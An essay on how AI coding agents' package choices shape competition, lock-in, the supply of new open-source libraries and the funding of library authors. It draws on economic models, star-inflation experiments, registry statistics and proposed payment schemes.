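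Agents write a lot of public code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites Li and co-authors, who counted more than 456,000 changes proposed by five agents within six months. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents "already ubiquitous" in the newer projects it examined. Models also tend to suggest popular packages. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), the median recommended library had 6,962 stars and 1,140 dependent projects.

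New models may learn their preferences from code that older models wrote, but this is less certain. AI companies can filter what they collect, and *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) argues that collecting ever more code from GitHub now brings little improvement. The paper also describes a second route, in which developers train agents on the agents' own attempts at tasks and reward the attempts that work. This tends to amplify what a model already does. If an agent always tries the famous package first and the program works, training rewards that choice without testing a newer one.

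Another, shorter loop involves no training. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents from two companies on small additions to existing programs. When the program contained no earlier example to follow, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. When the existing code did the opposite of that default, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 trials. These were choices of coding style, such as how to name a field, and agents may treat packages differently. If they don't, an early choice of package will tend to last for the life of a program, and different agents will tend to make the same early choice.

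### A hundred past uses against one

Whether a loop makes a lead grow depends on how strongly past use affects each new choice. Suppose 100 public programs use an established database package and one uses an equally good newcomer, so the newcomer starts with a share of about 1 percent. A model learns from those 101 programs and then makes 1,000 choices between the two packages.

| Choice is proportional to | Newcomer's chance each time | Newcomer's expected new uses | Newcomer's share afterwards |
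|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of past use | 1 in 11 | 91 | 8.4% |
| past use | 1 in 101 | 10 | 1.0% |
| the square of past use | 1 in 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the incumbent's lead grows from 99 uses to about 1,080, but its share of the total stays the same. A newcomer's author would see the gap widen every month even though the model only reproduces the proportions it learned. The model makes the market more unequal only in the last row.

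One reason to use the square is that a language model's temperature setting can produce it. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word. At a temperature of 1, a model that had learned the proportions exactly would name the newcomer once in 101 times. At 0.5, its choices would follow the squares, and at zero it would name the incumbent every time. Real agents also search, read and reason before choosing, so we can't tell from temperature alone how strongly past use affects their choices.

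The table assumes that the model learns once and stays fixed. If it learned from every choice, the newcomer would still expect about ten uses in the proportional case, but luck would matter much more. The newcomer would have a 9 percent chance of getting none, because each early miss would lower its later chances. In the squared case, its chance of getting even one of the 1,000 uses would be below 1 percent.

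According to a theorem in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018), the long-run outcome of such processes depends on the power to which past use is raised. If the power is above 1, one option eventually gets every further choice. If it is exactly 1, the shares settle at levels that depend on early luck, and if it is below 1, they even out.

An early lead can take a very long time to even out. When the power is a quarter, if both options have ten times as many past uses, the newcomer needs about a thousand times as many further choices to catch up. A lead that fades in theory could therefore outlast a new author's project. Oliveira (2018) shows in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when the power is above 1, an option that holds more than half of a large number of past choices will most likely stay ahead.

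Suppose the newcomer is twice as good, which in the economists' model gives it 2.8 times the incumbent's weight. On quality alone, it would win 739 of the 1,000 choices. If its weight is also proportional to past use, it wins only about 28. Its share grows, though, and if the AI model kept learning, the newcomer would typically overtake the incumbent after about 3,000 choices. If the weight depended on the square of past use instead, the newcomer would almost certainly never catch up.

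### Lock-in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a market can settle on one technology for reasons that have little to do with merit. His model has two new technologies and two kinds of buyer, and each kind of buyer naturally prefers a different technology. Buyers arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

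Suppose half of all programmers prefer package A and half prefer package B, each by ten points, and every earlier user adds a tenth of a point to a package's value. At first, people follow their own preferences and the lead shifts between the packages. Once either package is more than 100 users ahead, its extra value outweighs everyone's preference for the other, and all later programmers choose it. Although every programmer chose sensibly, the losing package might have become the better one with more users. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

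Competing technologies that improve with use can coexist without lock-in if the benefit of further use levels off. Much of what packages gain from their users seems likely to level off, since the thousandth answered question helps less than the tenth. Technologies can also share a market when users' needs differ enough. According to Arthur, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton.

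Agents could strengthen or weaken early leads. A model that has seen thousands of programs using a package probably makes fewer mistakes with it, which helps the user but also creates a new reason for lock-in. But agents can also make it easier to leave a package. A team that would never spend three weeks replacing its database package might let an agent do it over a weekend. Arthur's model doesn't cover this effect, because nobody in it switches after choosing.

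Fleder and Hosanagar studied how a recommender can make a product's lead grow even if the product doesn't improve with use. Their simplest model has two products and a recommender that always suggests the current leader. Each buyer accepts the suggestion with a fixed probability and otherwise follows their own taste. If programmers accepted an agent's choice 70 percent of the time, the rate in the paper's main example, one of two equally good packages would end up with 85 percent of the users and the other with 15 percent, and early luck would determine which one led.

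In the same model, a package that arrived after its rival had built a large lead would level off at 30 percent, even if every programmer choosing alone preferred it. This is an extreme case because the recommender's choice depends only on which product is ahead.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 buyers and 50 products with recommendation methods like those online shops used. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few take nearly all sales. A standard recommender raised the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81. A version that played down popular products still raised it to 0.74. With that version, the average buyer bought a wider range of products than before, but buyers were discovering the same ones.

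Daniotti and colleagues found that programmers who use AI try slightly more new libraries, but programmers as a group can still converge on fewer packages. A later simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), found that with nearly every recommender it tested, individual users explored more while the diversity of purchases across all users fell by up to 28 percent. The exception was the most accurate recommender, which returned overall diversity to about its starting level when users relied on it completely.

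### Whether people chose more fairly

Programmers also follow popularity, so agents could do better than they do. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave their simulated buyers a list of the five bestsellers instead of personal recommendations, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.85, higher than with either recommender. If people used to pick from the top of a popularity list, replacing the list with a recommender would make the market less concentrated.

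Experiments in other fields have found that people follow one another's choices. Shen and Sood cite an artificial music market in which displaying download counts made the leading songs more successful. They also cite an experiment on a social news site, where fake upvotes raised later ratings, except for posts about information technology.

Their own experiment tested this with software. They chose 100 of their 622 new Python packages at random and asked people they knew to star them on GitHub, which gave each package about 20 stars. They also bought 50 stars from a vendor for each of 25 of those packages. The table shows how many more downloads the median starred package had than the median package left alone, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

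| 2023 | Median downloads, no added stars | Effect of about 20 stars | Effect of about 70 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 84 | +8 (−26 to +42) | +14 (−86 to +114) |
| 21 August | 119 | +28 (−28 to +84) | +7 (−93 to +107) |
| 21 September | 140 | +20 (−44 to +84) | −7 (−104 to +90) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide. In June, 70 stars could have more than doubled a package's downloads without the experiment detecting it. The result for 20 stars is more informative because it makes an increase of more than about 50% unlikely by that date. Anyone who looked closely could also have seen that the bought stars came from accounts only a few weeks old.

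In a second, much larger experiment, Shen and Sood had a script download each of 4,814 randomly chosen Python packages 100 times and compared them with 19,102 others. The median package in the first group gained no further downloads as a result. For average downloads, which a few huge packages dominate, the researchers could rule out only effects larger than about 73 percent. PyPI doesn't show download counts on a package's own page, so few programmers are likely to have noticed the change.

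The experiments suggest that modestly inflating a new package's numbers does little to help it. They provide much less evidence about the effect of visibility, because Shen and Sood designed the first experiment to avoid increasing it. They added too few stars to put a package on GitHub's list of trending projects, and the people who gave the stars had followers with unrelated interests. A star count can influence only people who are already looking at a package's page, so the added stars may have had little effect because almost nobody visited. The researchers could not check this because GitHub doesn't publish visitor numbers.

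By 20 May, the owners of 37 of the 522 packages without added stars had deleted their GitHub pages or made them private, compared with 3 of the 100 that received stars. Shen and Sood think the stars may have encouraged owners to keep going. But the difference, 7 percent versus 3 percent, is small enough to be due to chance, and some pages may have disappeared before any stars arrived.

Shen and Sood think programmers may ignore stars because a bad choice of package wastes their time, which gives them a reason to look at the code. They expect less of that scrutiny when an agent chooses. *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, the published version (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026), repeats the warning that faked popularity may work better in agentic coding. Neither experiment included agents, so this is a prediction. The researchers suggest testing it by giving agents the same choice of packages several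 times with different star counts and download figures.

### Agents that read the manual

The best reason for optimism is that an agent can judge a package without waiting for other people to try it. Trying an unknown database package might take a programmer an afternoon, so she has good reason to let others try it first. An agent can read the manual, write a small test program and run it in minutes. If agents did this routinely, a good package could get its first users on the day it appeared.

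Recommender systems that compare product descriptions instead of purchase records can suggest an item that has never sold. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers a simulation in which a system of this kind made sales less concentrated, while one based on similar users' purchases made them more concentrated. An agent that reads several packages' manuals before choosing resembles the first kind of system, and one that picks a package name from memory resembles the second.

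Methods that help new packages may make other recommendations less accurate. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* found that identifying items by text helped with new items but made recommendations worse for established ones. Some methods for online shops are also less suitable for packages. *AliBoost* (2025), which describes a system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, lists research that borrows data from established items or generates artificial purchase records for new ones, but an artificial record of use would be a poor reason to install a database package.

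How an agent presents what it finds could matter as much as whether it reads. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the recommender that played down popular products slightly reduced concentration when its recommendations only made buyers aware of a product, but increased concentration when they also made buyers more likely to buy it. An agent that lists three suitable packages and lets the programmer decide is close to the first case, while an agent that chooses a package and installs it goes well beyond the second.

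Easy testing helps only the packages that an agent decides to test. With thousands of candidates, the agent needs a shortlist, and if it ranks them by downloads or stars, the cold start problem remains because new packages have few of either. The test results also usually stay with one user. Others could learn from a programmer who tried a new package and wrote about it, but an agent's successful test may leave no public trace except a line in a list of dependencies.

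### Data that would show the loop

Rising concentration alone would not show that the loop exists, because good packages also gain users on merit. Researchers would need to trace the full loop, from public code to a model's choices, and from those choices to the next model.

Researchers could run a small-scale test of whether early leads grow, using a model whose training data they control. They could train several copies, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 programs that use a particular package, and record how often each copy chooses that package over an equally good rival. This would show directly whether the rate at which the model chooses a package rises more or less than in proportion to the package's past use. They could then train a second generation on code written by the first and see whether the differences grew.

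Public code could show whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Researchers would compare each package's share of existing code in one year with its share of new uses in the next, separately for people and agents. If the share of new uses rose more than proportionally with existing share only for agents, that would be strong evidence that agents widen leads more than people do. Researchers would have to account for differences in quality, perhaps by comparing packages that performed equally well in tests.

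Agents' code is hard to separate from people's. Malo and colleagues found that Claude Code accounts for 87 percent of the commits they could attribute to agents, so a study based on visible labels would mostly describe one product. *Agentic Very Much!* calls for better ways to detect agents whose users don't disclose them. Without those, a study comparing agents with people would count some agents' choices as human.

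The shift from Prisma to Drizzle shows that a feedback loop can be weaker than other influences. If a later model had chosen each package in proportion to the square of its share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, Prisma's share would have risen from 79 percent to about 93 percent. Instead, Fable 5, whose training data ended some months after Sonnet 4.5's release, almost never chose Prisma.

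## Competition and innovation among libraries

Drizzle's gain at Prisma's expense helped a younger package but reduced variety in the models' choices. Economists often measure variety by the effective number of products, which is the number of equally popular products that would give the same concentration. Sonnet 4.5 split its choices 79 to 21, an effective number of 1.5 packages, while Fable 5 split them 13 to 1, an effective number of 1.15.

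People who worry that AI agents will harm competition and innovation among libraries may mean different things. They may fear that fewer new packages will appear, or that each new package will have less chance of displacing an established one. They may also fear that programs will use a narrower range of packages, however many the registries hold, or that new packages will mostly repeat what old ones do.

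Competition among libraries, a new project's chance of success, and innovation can move in different directions. Suppose 1,000 new packages appear in one year and 20 of them overtake an incumbent. A few years later, 3,000 appear and 30 succeed. Incumbents now lose to newcomers more often, but each author's chance has halved, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If most of the 3,000 packages format dates, they also add little innovation.

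### New packages since 2025

Malo and colleagues measured the supply of new packages with an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to monthly counts before an event and then estimates how later counts depart from it. The two events were December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and February 2025, when the first coding agents arrived. The fitted line could jump, change slope, or both at each date. The method also adjusts for regular differences between months of the year.

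To leave out abandoned uploads, the researchers counted a PyPI project only if it had a second release within 90 days, and a package on crates.io, the Rust registry, only if it had more than one version. The table shows how the trends changed, in log points a year, which are close to percentage points of yearly growth when small. Large values correspond to even larger percentage changes.

| Series | Change in trend after December 2022 | Further change after February 2025 |
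|---|---|---|
| New packages, PyPI (Python) | −15.5 | +17.9 |
| New packages, crates.io (Rust) | −19.3 | +119.6 |
| New packages, RubyGems (Ruby) | +10.4 | +84.9 |
| New packages, Packagist (PHP) | −5.8 | +55.1 |
| Downloads, npm (JavaScript) | −41.2 | +59.8 |
| Downloads, PyPI | not significant | +25.1 |
| Installs, Packagist | −16.5 | not significant |

The trend in new packages worsened at three of the four registries after ChatGPT's release, then improved at all four after agents arrived. On PyPI, average growth in new packages fell from 26 percent a year to 1 percent, then rose to 23 percent. That is roughly the old rate, but it hasn't made up for the slow years. On crates.io, growth fell from 39 percent to 19 percent, then rose to 123 percent, which is much harder to explain as a return to normal.

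The timing is weaker evidence for a link to agents than the table suggests. When Malo and colleagues moved the second date month by month between August 2024 and August 2025, the trend fit better whichever month they used, but the best-fitting month varied. It was August 2024 for PyPI, before the agents existed, and August 2025 for crates.io and Packagist. All three are at the edge of the range, so the real turning points may lie outside it. Registry policies, spam and changes in who writes software could also have contributed.

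Downloads on npm and PyPI also sped up, but agents that reinstall packages for every task would produce the same pattern. The study doesn't count new npm packages, and the nearest evidence on them is Socket's report of a doubling.

People also created 67 percent more public repositories on GitHub in the latest twelve months than in the twelve months before. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded changes 80 percent more often than a year earlier, compared with a usual yearly increase of 15 percent. The rise occurred in 99 percent of the 184 economies in the data.

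### More releases, but no more use

A larger supply helps competition only if people use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked each month's new apps for their first three months. They counted an app as missing even a modest audience if it had fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions.

| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, latest | Share failing to reach a modest audience |
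|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | 79% → 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | 18% → 31% |

Total use of new apps was flat on the first two marketplaces and continued to fall on the third. There was no acceleration in new software on a fourth marketplace, SourceForge.

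Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not give people better matches for their needs, because a well-matched app would have passed these low thresholds. The shares don't fully support that conclusion. The share of new iOS apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but the number reaching ten still rises if new apps increase by more than half, and by April 2026 they had at least doubled. The comparison is rough because the shares cover 2025 and the app counts run later. But more new apps than before may be finding a small audience, even as a typical new app's chances get worse.

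The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people never find them. Figures that Malo and colleagues collected from Hacker News, a forum where programmers announce projects, suggest that discovery is at least part of the problem. Monthly announcements there rose from 823 in early 2022 to 3,846 over the last year, and from 3.3 to 12.9 percent of all posts. A new package now has to stand out among nearly five times as many launches.

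New libraries may gain users more easily than new apps. People have limited time for apps, but a program can use fifty more packages without taking up more of its users' time, and an agent can install a package that its user has never heard of. Researchers could test this by tracking the packages released each month and counting the independent projects that depend on them three months later.

### Short run or long run?

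The rise in supply looks more like the January paper's short run, in which only developers use agents, than its long run, in which far fewer people start projects. The fit is imperfect, though, because the number of published packages does not rise in the model's short run, whereas the registries have many more packages than before and the app stores have more releases that hardly anyone uses.

The fit improves if the cost of publishing has also halved. The paper's formulas then describe the app stores fairly well, giving 27 percent more projects than before AI, twice as many published packages, 14 percent lower average quality, and half as many users for the average package.

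The predicted long-run decline has not happened so far, but rising supply in 2026 doesn't rule it out. The decline depends on most users working through agents and on developers having had time to notice that they have lost users' attention. It might first appear as a fall in the number of new packages still maintained two years later, even as uploads keep rising. Screening for packages with a second release within 90 days would miss this, especially since an agent can produce a second release in minutes.

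### When the agent writes the function itself

Every user in the model chooses a package. In practice, an agent can write the code itself instead. If the online shop needs to check that a postcode is valid, the agent can install a package or write thirty lines of its own code.

The work of relying on a package depends little on its size. Somebody has to decide whether to trust it, install its updates and respond if an attacker takes it over. Writing the code instead takes more work the longer and harder it is. Suppose a package that checks postcodes takes two hours a year to look after. Importing it made sense when writing the check by hand took a day, but not once an agent can write and test it in ten minutes. Small packages therefore lose their advantage first, since a database package would still take far longer to replace than to look after.

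Lawson (2025) discusses his most popular npm package, blob-util, in *The fate of “small” open source*. The package is a small set of tools for handling Blobs, JavaScript objects that hold raw data such as an image. It is about ten years old and still gets more than 5 million downloads a week. Lawson thinks most developers would now have a language model write those tools, and he found that Claude would readily do so. He concludes that "the era of small, low-value libraries like blob-util is over" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He adds that such libraries were already declining because browsers and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, had been taking over their functions.

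An old small package can last for years because existing programs keep installing it. A new one has no such programs and must attract people whose AI agents could write the same code on request. The number of small packages in use could therefore stay steady for some time after launching a new one has stopped making sense.

Besides size, it matters whether a task is already well defined and whether its output can be checked. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a team that asked Claude to write a converter for mathematical formulas, from a web format to the one used by Microsoft Office, instead of adopting a package. After an hour, Claude had produced 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests, and the converter handled the team's examples on the first attempt. The job suited an agent because both formats already existed and the team could check the output against Microsoft's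 own developer tools. The team warns that one success doesn't mean everyone should replace their converters.

In the paper's approach, called use-case-oriented regeneration, an agent rewrites only the part of a package that a particular program uses. This puts some large packages at risk of being replaced too. A 50,000-line package is easy to replace if each user needs only 300 of those lines, even though nobody would rewrite all of it.

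Agents sometimes write new code when reusing existing code would be better. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that worked on seaborn, a Python package for charts. The agent first wrote a function that centres numbers within groups. Its next task built on that function and mentioned it by name. The agent read the function's full code but wrote the same logic again instead of calling it. Its solution took 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution, and passed all ten tests. This is a single case, and the code was inside one project rather than in an outside package. But if agents treat packages similarly, package authors could lose users to worse code written by agents, because the tests don't penalise duplication.

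Existing packages can also lose users if an agent replaces them with local code that does the same job. Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, include this option in their study of how an agent could change the dependencies of Flask, the Python web framework. They call for explicit agreements on what a dependency change must preserve, and for independent checks that it does.

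It is unclear how often agents rewrite a package's functionality in ordinary work instead of adding the package. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3 percent of agents' changes added a dependency, which could reflect frequent rewriting, use of packages already in the project, or both.

Generated code also affects variety and novelty differently. A thousand shops with their own postcode checks have more variety among them than a thousand shops that share one package, but none of them can install another's improvements. If many of the checks contain the same mistake, people have to find and fix it separately in each shop. (An attacker would also find it harder to break them all at once.)

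Packages should last longest where mistakes are hard to detect or where many programs have to agree. Encryption code can pass every test and still be insecure, and a database package has to preserve orders when the server crashes. Authors of such packages have less to fear from generated code. But these projects are hard to start, and new authors used to be able to begin by publishing a small helper that one person could write in a weekend.

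### Rebuilding a whole project

Agents can also copy entire projects. In a traditional "clean room" rebuild, one group studies a program and describes what it does, and a second group writes new code from the description without seeing the original. Willison says coding agents are "extraordinarily good" at a weird version of this process, and asks whether people could use it to change an open-source project's licence.

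That matters most for copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Some companies publish a package under such a licence and sell exemptions to customers who don't want to share their own code. If a customer can have an agent rewrite the package, the exemption is worth less. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) compares rewrites that agents make while seeing the original code with programs that people wrote for the same task without seeing it. The title means that a rewrite can look different from the original without being independent of it. Until courts settle such cases, new authors can't be sure how much a copyleft licence protects them.

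Malo and colleagues describe the most visible rebuild of 2026, the Craft suite, whose twelve open-source applications are modelled on Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and other well-known commercial programs. Within twelve days, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61 percent of its commits credited an AI tool. In the suite's own roadmaps, the applications have a median rating of 50 percent ready for real work.

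The suite easily attracted attention. In those few days, 2,075 outsiders reported problems or made requests, and 876 proposed changes. People already knew what a free Photoshop would be for, so nobody had to explain it. A new project that copies a famous product can therefore avoid much of the cold start problem, but developers who make something new still have to explain what it does.

Easy copying helps newcomers challenge incumbents, since they can match the established features early and compete on whatever they do better. It is less helpful to new ideas, because a new package's author has less time to build a reputation or win customers if a rival can rebuild the package within days.

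The available counts of imitation show different trends. Repositories described as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new GitHub repositories in 2022 to 11.9 in the latest twelve months. On Hacker News, the share of announced projects described as an alternative fell slightly, from 1.50 to 1.25 percent. Both counts depend on how authors describe their work, and many imitations aren't labeled as alternatives.

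### Who gains when agents choose

Established packages benefit from any feedback loop through training data, and they also get more direct help. Willison reports that Anthropic has offered open-source maintainers six free months of a $200-a-month Claude subscription. To qualify, a maintainer needs a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly npm downloads. The median new Python package in Shen and Sood's study had 140 downloads after five months. Anthropic also invites applications from people who maintain something the ecosystem "quietly depends on", but that description fits an old, obscure package better than a new one.

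Well-known firms also have an advantage. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 225 founders and leaders of companies built on open source, 57 percent of whom named brand recognition and trust as their top competitive advantage. That is plausible when code is easy to write, and it is bad for a project that nobody has heard of. But these are leaders' views of what wins customers, and an agent may respond to a brand differently. Fable 5, for example, often mentioned the email service SendGrid but never chose it.

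The companies may also depend less on agents' choices than a lone author does. The Linux Foundation describes how developers adopt a product and executives later buy it, and 47 percent of respondents said their top challenge in growing was building the ability to sell to large companies. An agent might install the free package, but a salesperson still has to persuade someone to sign the contract, so an author without a sales team gets only the installation.

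AI companies are in the strongest position because they can own both the agent and the tools it uses. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and installs their packages. Clubic's *La guerre des agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI bought Ona, a start-up that supplies cloud environments for agents, in June 2026. On 4 November, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Pierre, whose open-source libraries Trees and Diffs already displayed files and code changes in OpenAI's Codex app.

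An agent's owner could get it to favour the owner's tools without explicitly telling it to, by including them in the agent's default setup, writing documentation with the agent in mind, or rewarding their use in training. Zhang and co-authors found that models favour particular cloud providers, so the concern has some basis, but none of these purchases is evidence that an agent now steers users towards its owner's packages. A good test would be to compare how often models choose Bun before and after the purchase. If Claude chose it more often afterwards while other companies' models kept choosing it at the same rate, ownership would be the likely reason.

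OpenAI's purchase of Pierre could also be good news for newcomers. Lü Qian (2026) writes in *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* that Pierre was founded only in 2023, had raised about $24 million, and will keep its open-source projects open. Its libraries had reached the users of a major coding agent because the agent's maker chose to build with them. The January model leaves out the chance of being bought, a reward that doesn't depend on how many people read a library's documentation, though a company hoping for such a sale has to please a handful of possible buyers.

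Lü describes the deal as a move into the territory of GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If companies that make agents also run the platforms where people store and review code, they could help new packages by showing them to agents early, or hold them back by ranking their own packages higher.

### Why less variety can be useful

When most programs use the same package, users get benefits that the model doesn't include. Programmers who change jobs already know it. Agents probably make fewer mistakes with it. Other packages can connect to it without supporting ten rivals, and a security researcher who checks it protects all its users at once.

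Standardisation also concentrates bug reports. In the earlier example, a maintainer with 40 direct users had an 87 percent chance of hearing about a fault. If those users were spread evenly over ten packages, each maintainer would have a 19 percent chance of hearing about a fault in her own. This benefit of standardisation shrinks as agents do more of the work, because fewer users report faults.

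The main drawback of a standard package is that one serious flaw in it can affect nearly every program. Users may also stay with it long after a better one appears. The harm from this depends on how difficult it is to switch.

### Cheaper switching and cheaper entry

Suppose a new database package would save a shop five hours of work a year. If switching takes 100 hours of staff time, the shop would need 20 years to recover that time, so it wouldn't switch. If an AI agent does the work and a person needs only ten hours to check it, the shop would recover those hours in two years. Established packages would then lose much of the protection they get from being hard to replace.

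Agents will save developers less work in switching packages when a program has few tests, since nobody can then be sure that the new version behaves like the old one. They will also save less work in replacing databases that hold years of live orders. A newcomer's own users can leave just as easily, perhaps for code that their agent writes.

In the model, easier switching between packages would mean a higher σ. If σ were 3 instead of 1.5, a package twice as good as its rival would get eight times as many users instead of 2.8 times as many. In this calculation, easier switching would greatly help a newcomer that is much better than the incumbent but would not help one that is only as good. A weaker newcomer that survives by suiting a few people would lose users.

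Cheaper development should also let more people compete. GitHub added 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024, although many may be inactive. The Linux Foundation's survey also found that nearly twice as many companies responded to AI by opening up their core product as by closing it. This is contrary to the January model's long-run prediction, but these companies mostly earn their money in ways the model leaves out.

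If the cost of publishing halved in the short run, users in the model would be 36 percent better off than before AI because they would have twice as many packages to choose from, even though average quality would be lower. This best case for a flood of new packages assumes that users can immediately tell which ones are good. If they can't, more choice also means more searching. Agents that read and test packages could make the assumption more realistic.

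New open-source applications have had mixed results against established products. Malo and colleagues tracked installations through Homebrew, a tool that Mac users install programs with. Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman, a program for testing how software services communicate, grew from almost no yearly installations to 75,820, or 54 percent of Postman's total. Postman's installations also grew. Bruno was launched before ChatGPT, so agents played no part in its launch. AppFlowy, an alternative to the note-taking program Notion, has only 2.4 percent as many installations as Notion.

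In a small sample of open-source alternatives to well-known products, projects launched before ChatGPT have a median of 167 contributors, while newer ones have a median of four. The older projects have had years longer to recruit people, so some of the newer ones may catch up.

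## Paying and publicising new packages when agents choose

Four contributors may work on a new project out of goodwill for a while, but Koren and colleagues' economic model assumes that developers start projects only if they expect a return. The economists therefore calculate how far the reward per user can fall before developers build fewer projects than they did before AI.

### How much AI-mediated users would have to contribute

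AI makes projects cheaper to build, so developers can accept a slightly lower reward. The number of projects built stays at or above its old level as long as

new reward per user / old reward per user ≥ (1−v)^ω

ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

The denominator of the second fraction measures how much more strongly developers respond to a change in their reward than to an equal percentage change in how useful AI makes packages. With the paper's values, it is about 3.3, which makes ω (omega) 0.1. At v = 0.7 and θ = 3, the limit is 0.3^0.1, or 0.89, so the reward per user can fall by only about 11 percent. But it falls by 70 percent if AI-mediated users contribute nothing.

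If the whole reward depends on use, each AI-mediated user has to contribute at least 84 percent of what a direct user does. If AI-mediated users contribute nothing, at least 84 percent of the reward has to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as grants. If half of the reward comes from such sources, each AI-mediated user has to contribute at least 68 percent of what a direct user does.

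The 84 percent figure depends on the paper's other values. It rises to 88 percent if θ is 4, and falls to 72 percent if existing software has a weight of two thirds in making new software. It is also a strict standard, because meeting it keeps the number of new projects from falling at all. The table shows the effects of smaller contributions, calculated from the paper's formulas at v = 0.7 with pre-AI levels set to 100.

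| Contribution of an AI-mediated user, compared with a direct user | Projects built | Packages published | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 30 | 64 |
| 35% | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| 84% | 100 | 89 | 144 |
| 100% | 116 | 100 | 157 |

A contribution of 35 percent would leave users as well off as they were before AI, though with little more than half as many new projects. That would be enough for a government that cared only about users. Getting as many people to launch projects as before would take a contribution more than twice as large.

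The theorem gives the total that maintainers need, but a payment scheme also has to decide who gets the money.

### Payment by use

Koren and colleagues' main proposal is a "Spotify for open source", in which AI platforms share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how much agents use their packages. Coding assistants already identify the packages they import, and the platforms already meter their customers' usage in detail. The economists think an audited count of the packages that agents load would cost little to collect and reveal little about users. Anyone could still install packages for free under this proposal, contrary to Masiero's report that the economists want open source to be available only for a fee.

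Whitacre once similarly suggested adding a line for open source to large cloud providers' invoices. The economists write that the infrastructure largely exists and that only "coordination and will" are missing. After discussing his idea with a couple of companies, Whitacre became convinced that both are very hard to secure.

Hackaday objects that the money would go to the packages that agents already favour. It notes that about 80 percent of artists on Spotify are rarely played and earn practically nothing, and it expects the same for packages that are rare in training data.

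New packages would earn little from per-download payments even if agents were unbiased. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* puts registry downloads at about 10 trillion a year. If AI companies spread $1 billion a year evenly over those downloads, each would earn a hundredth of a cent. The median new Python package in Shen and Sood's study had 140 downloads in about five months, which would have earned it 1.4 cents.

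Incumbent bias would reduce a newcomer's share further. In the earlier illustration, a newcomer with a tenth of an incumbent's weight gets 37 percent of the users it would get under unbiased selection. If every use brings the same payment, its earnings fall to 37 percent as well. Payment by use therefore makes the bias reduce the author's reward, which it did not do when AI-mediated use paid nothing.

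The next table applies this to the project that had 40 users before AI. The project's old reward is set at 100, and the author needs about 35 to make publishing worthwhile.

| | AI-mediated use unpaid | Equal pay, unbiased agents | Equal pay, a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before other developers adjust | 30 | 100 | 37 |
| Long run | 108 | 93 | 34 |

At first, the payment scheme helps even a newcomer that agents mostly pass over, because the newcomer gets 37 instead of 30. In the long run, the scheme hurts that newcomer because it keeps rival packages from disappearing. Agents send those rivals most of the users, and the newcomer falls just short of being worth publishing. Without payments, most of the rivals would disappear, and the newcomer would do well from its direct users.

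This is a poor reason to reject the scheme. The reward of 108 arrives only after 70 percent of packages have disappeared, which could take more than a decade, and users are much worse off by then. The calculation also applies the handicap to only one package. If agents treated every new package this way, fewer developers would start one, and the incumbents would face less competition than assumed in the table. But the calculation shows that a scheme can preserve the supply of packages while making it harder for a new one to enter the market.

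### Reserving money for newcomers

A floor payment would give every package a minimum amount, however few users it had. If the AI companies set aside $10 million of their $1 billion for this and divided it among the 840,419 npm packages that Koren and colleagues count, each would get about $12 a year. That wouldn't persuade anyone to maintain a package, but the roughly $12,000 a year from a thousand packages would persuade someone to have an agent upload them.

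A reserved share would work better. The companies could set aside the same $10 million for packages less than two years old and divide it among them by use. If agents installed every new package only a tenth as often as they otherwise would, each package's share of the money would stay the same. A package that agents never install would still get nothing. The scheme would also need a rule to stop incumbents from qualifying by republishing old code under a new name.

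Funders could also pay more for a package's first uses than for later ones. If payment were proportional to the square root of use, a package with 100 uses would earn a tenth as much as one with 10,000, instead of a hundredth. But the owner of the larger package could split it into 100 small ones with 100 uses each and earn ten times as much as before. JavaScript already has many tiny packages, even without this incentive.

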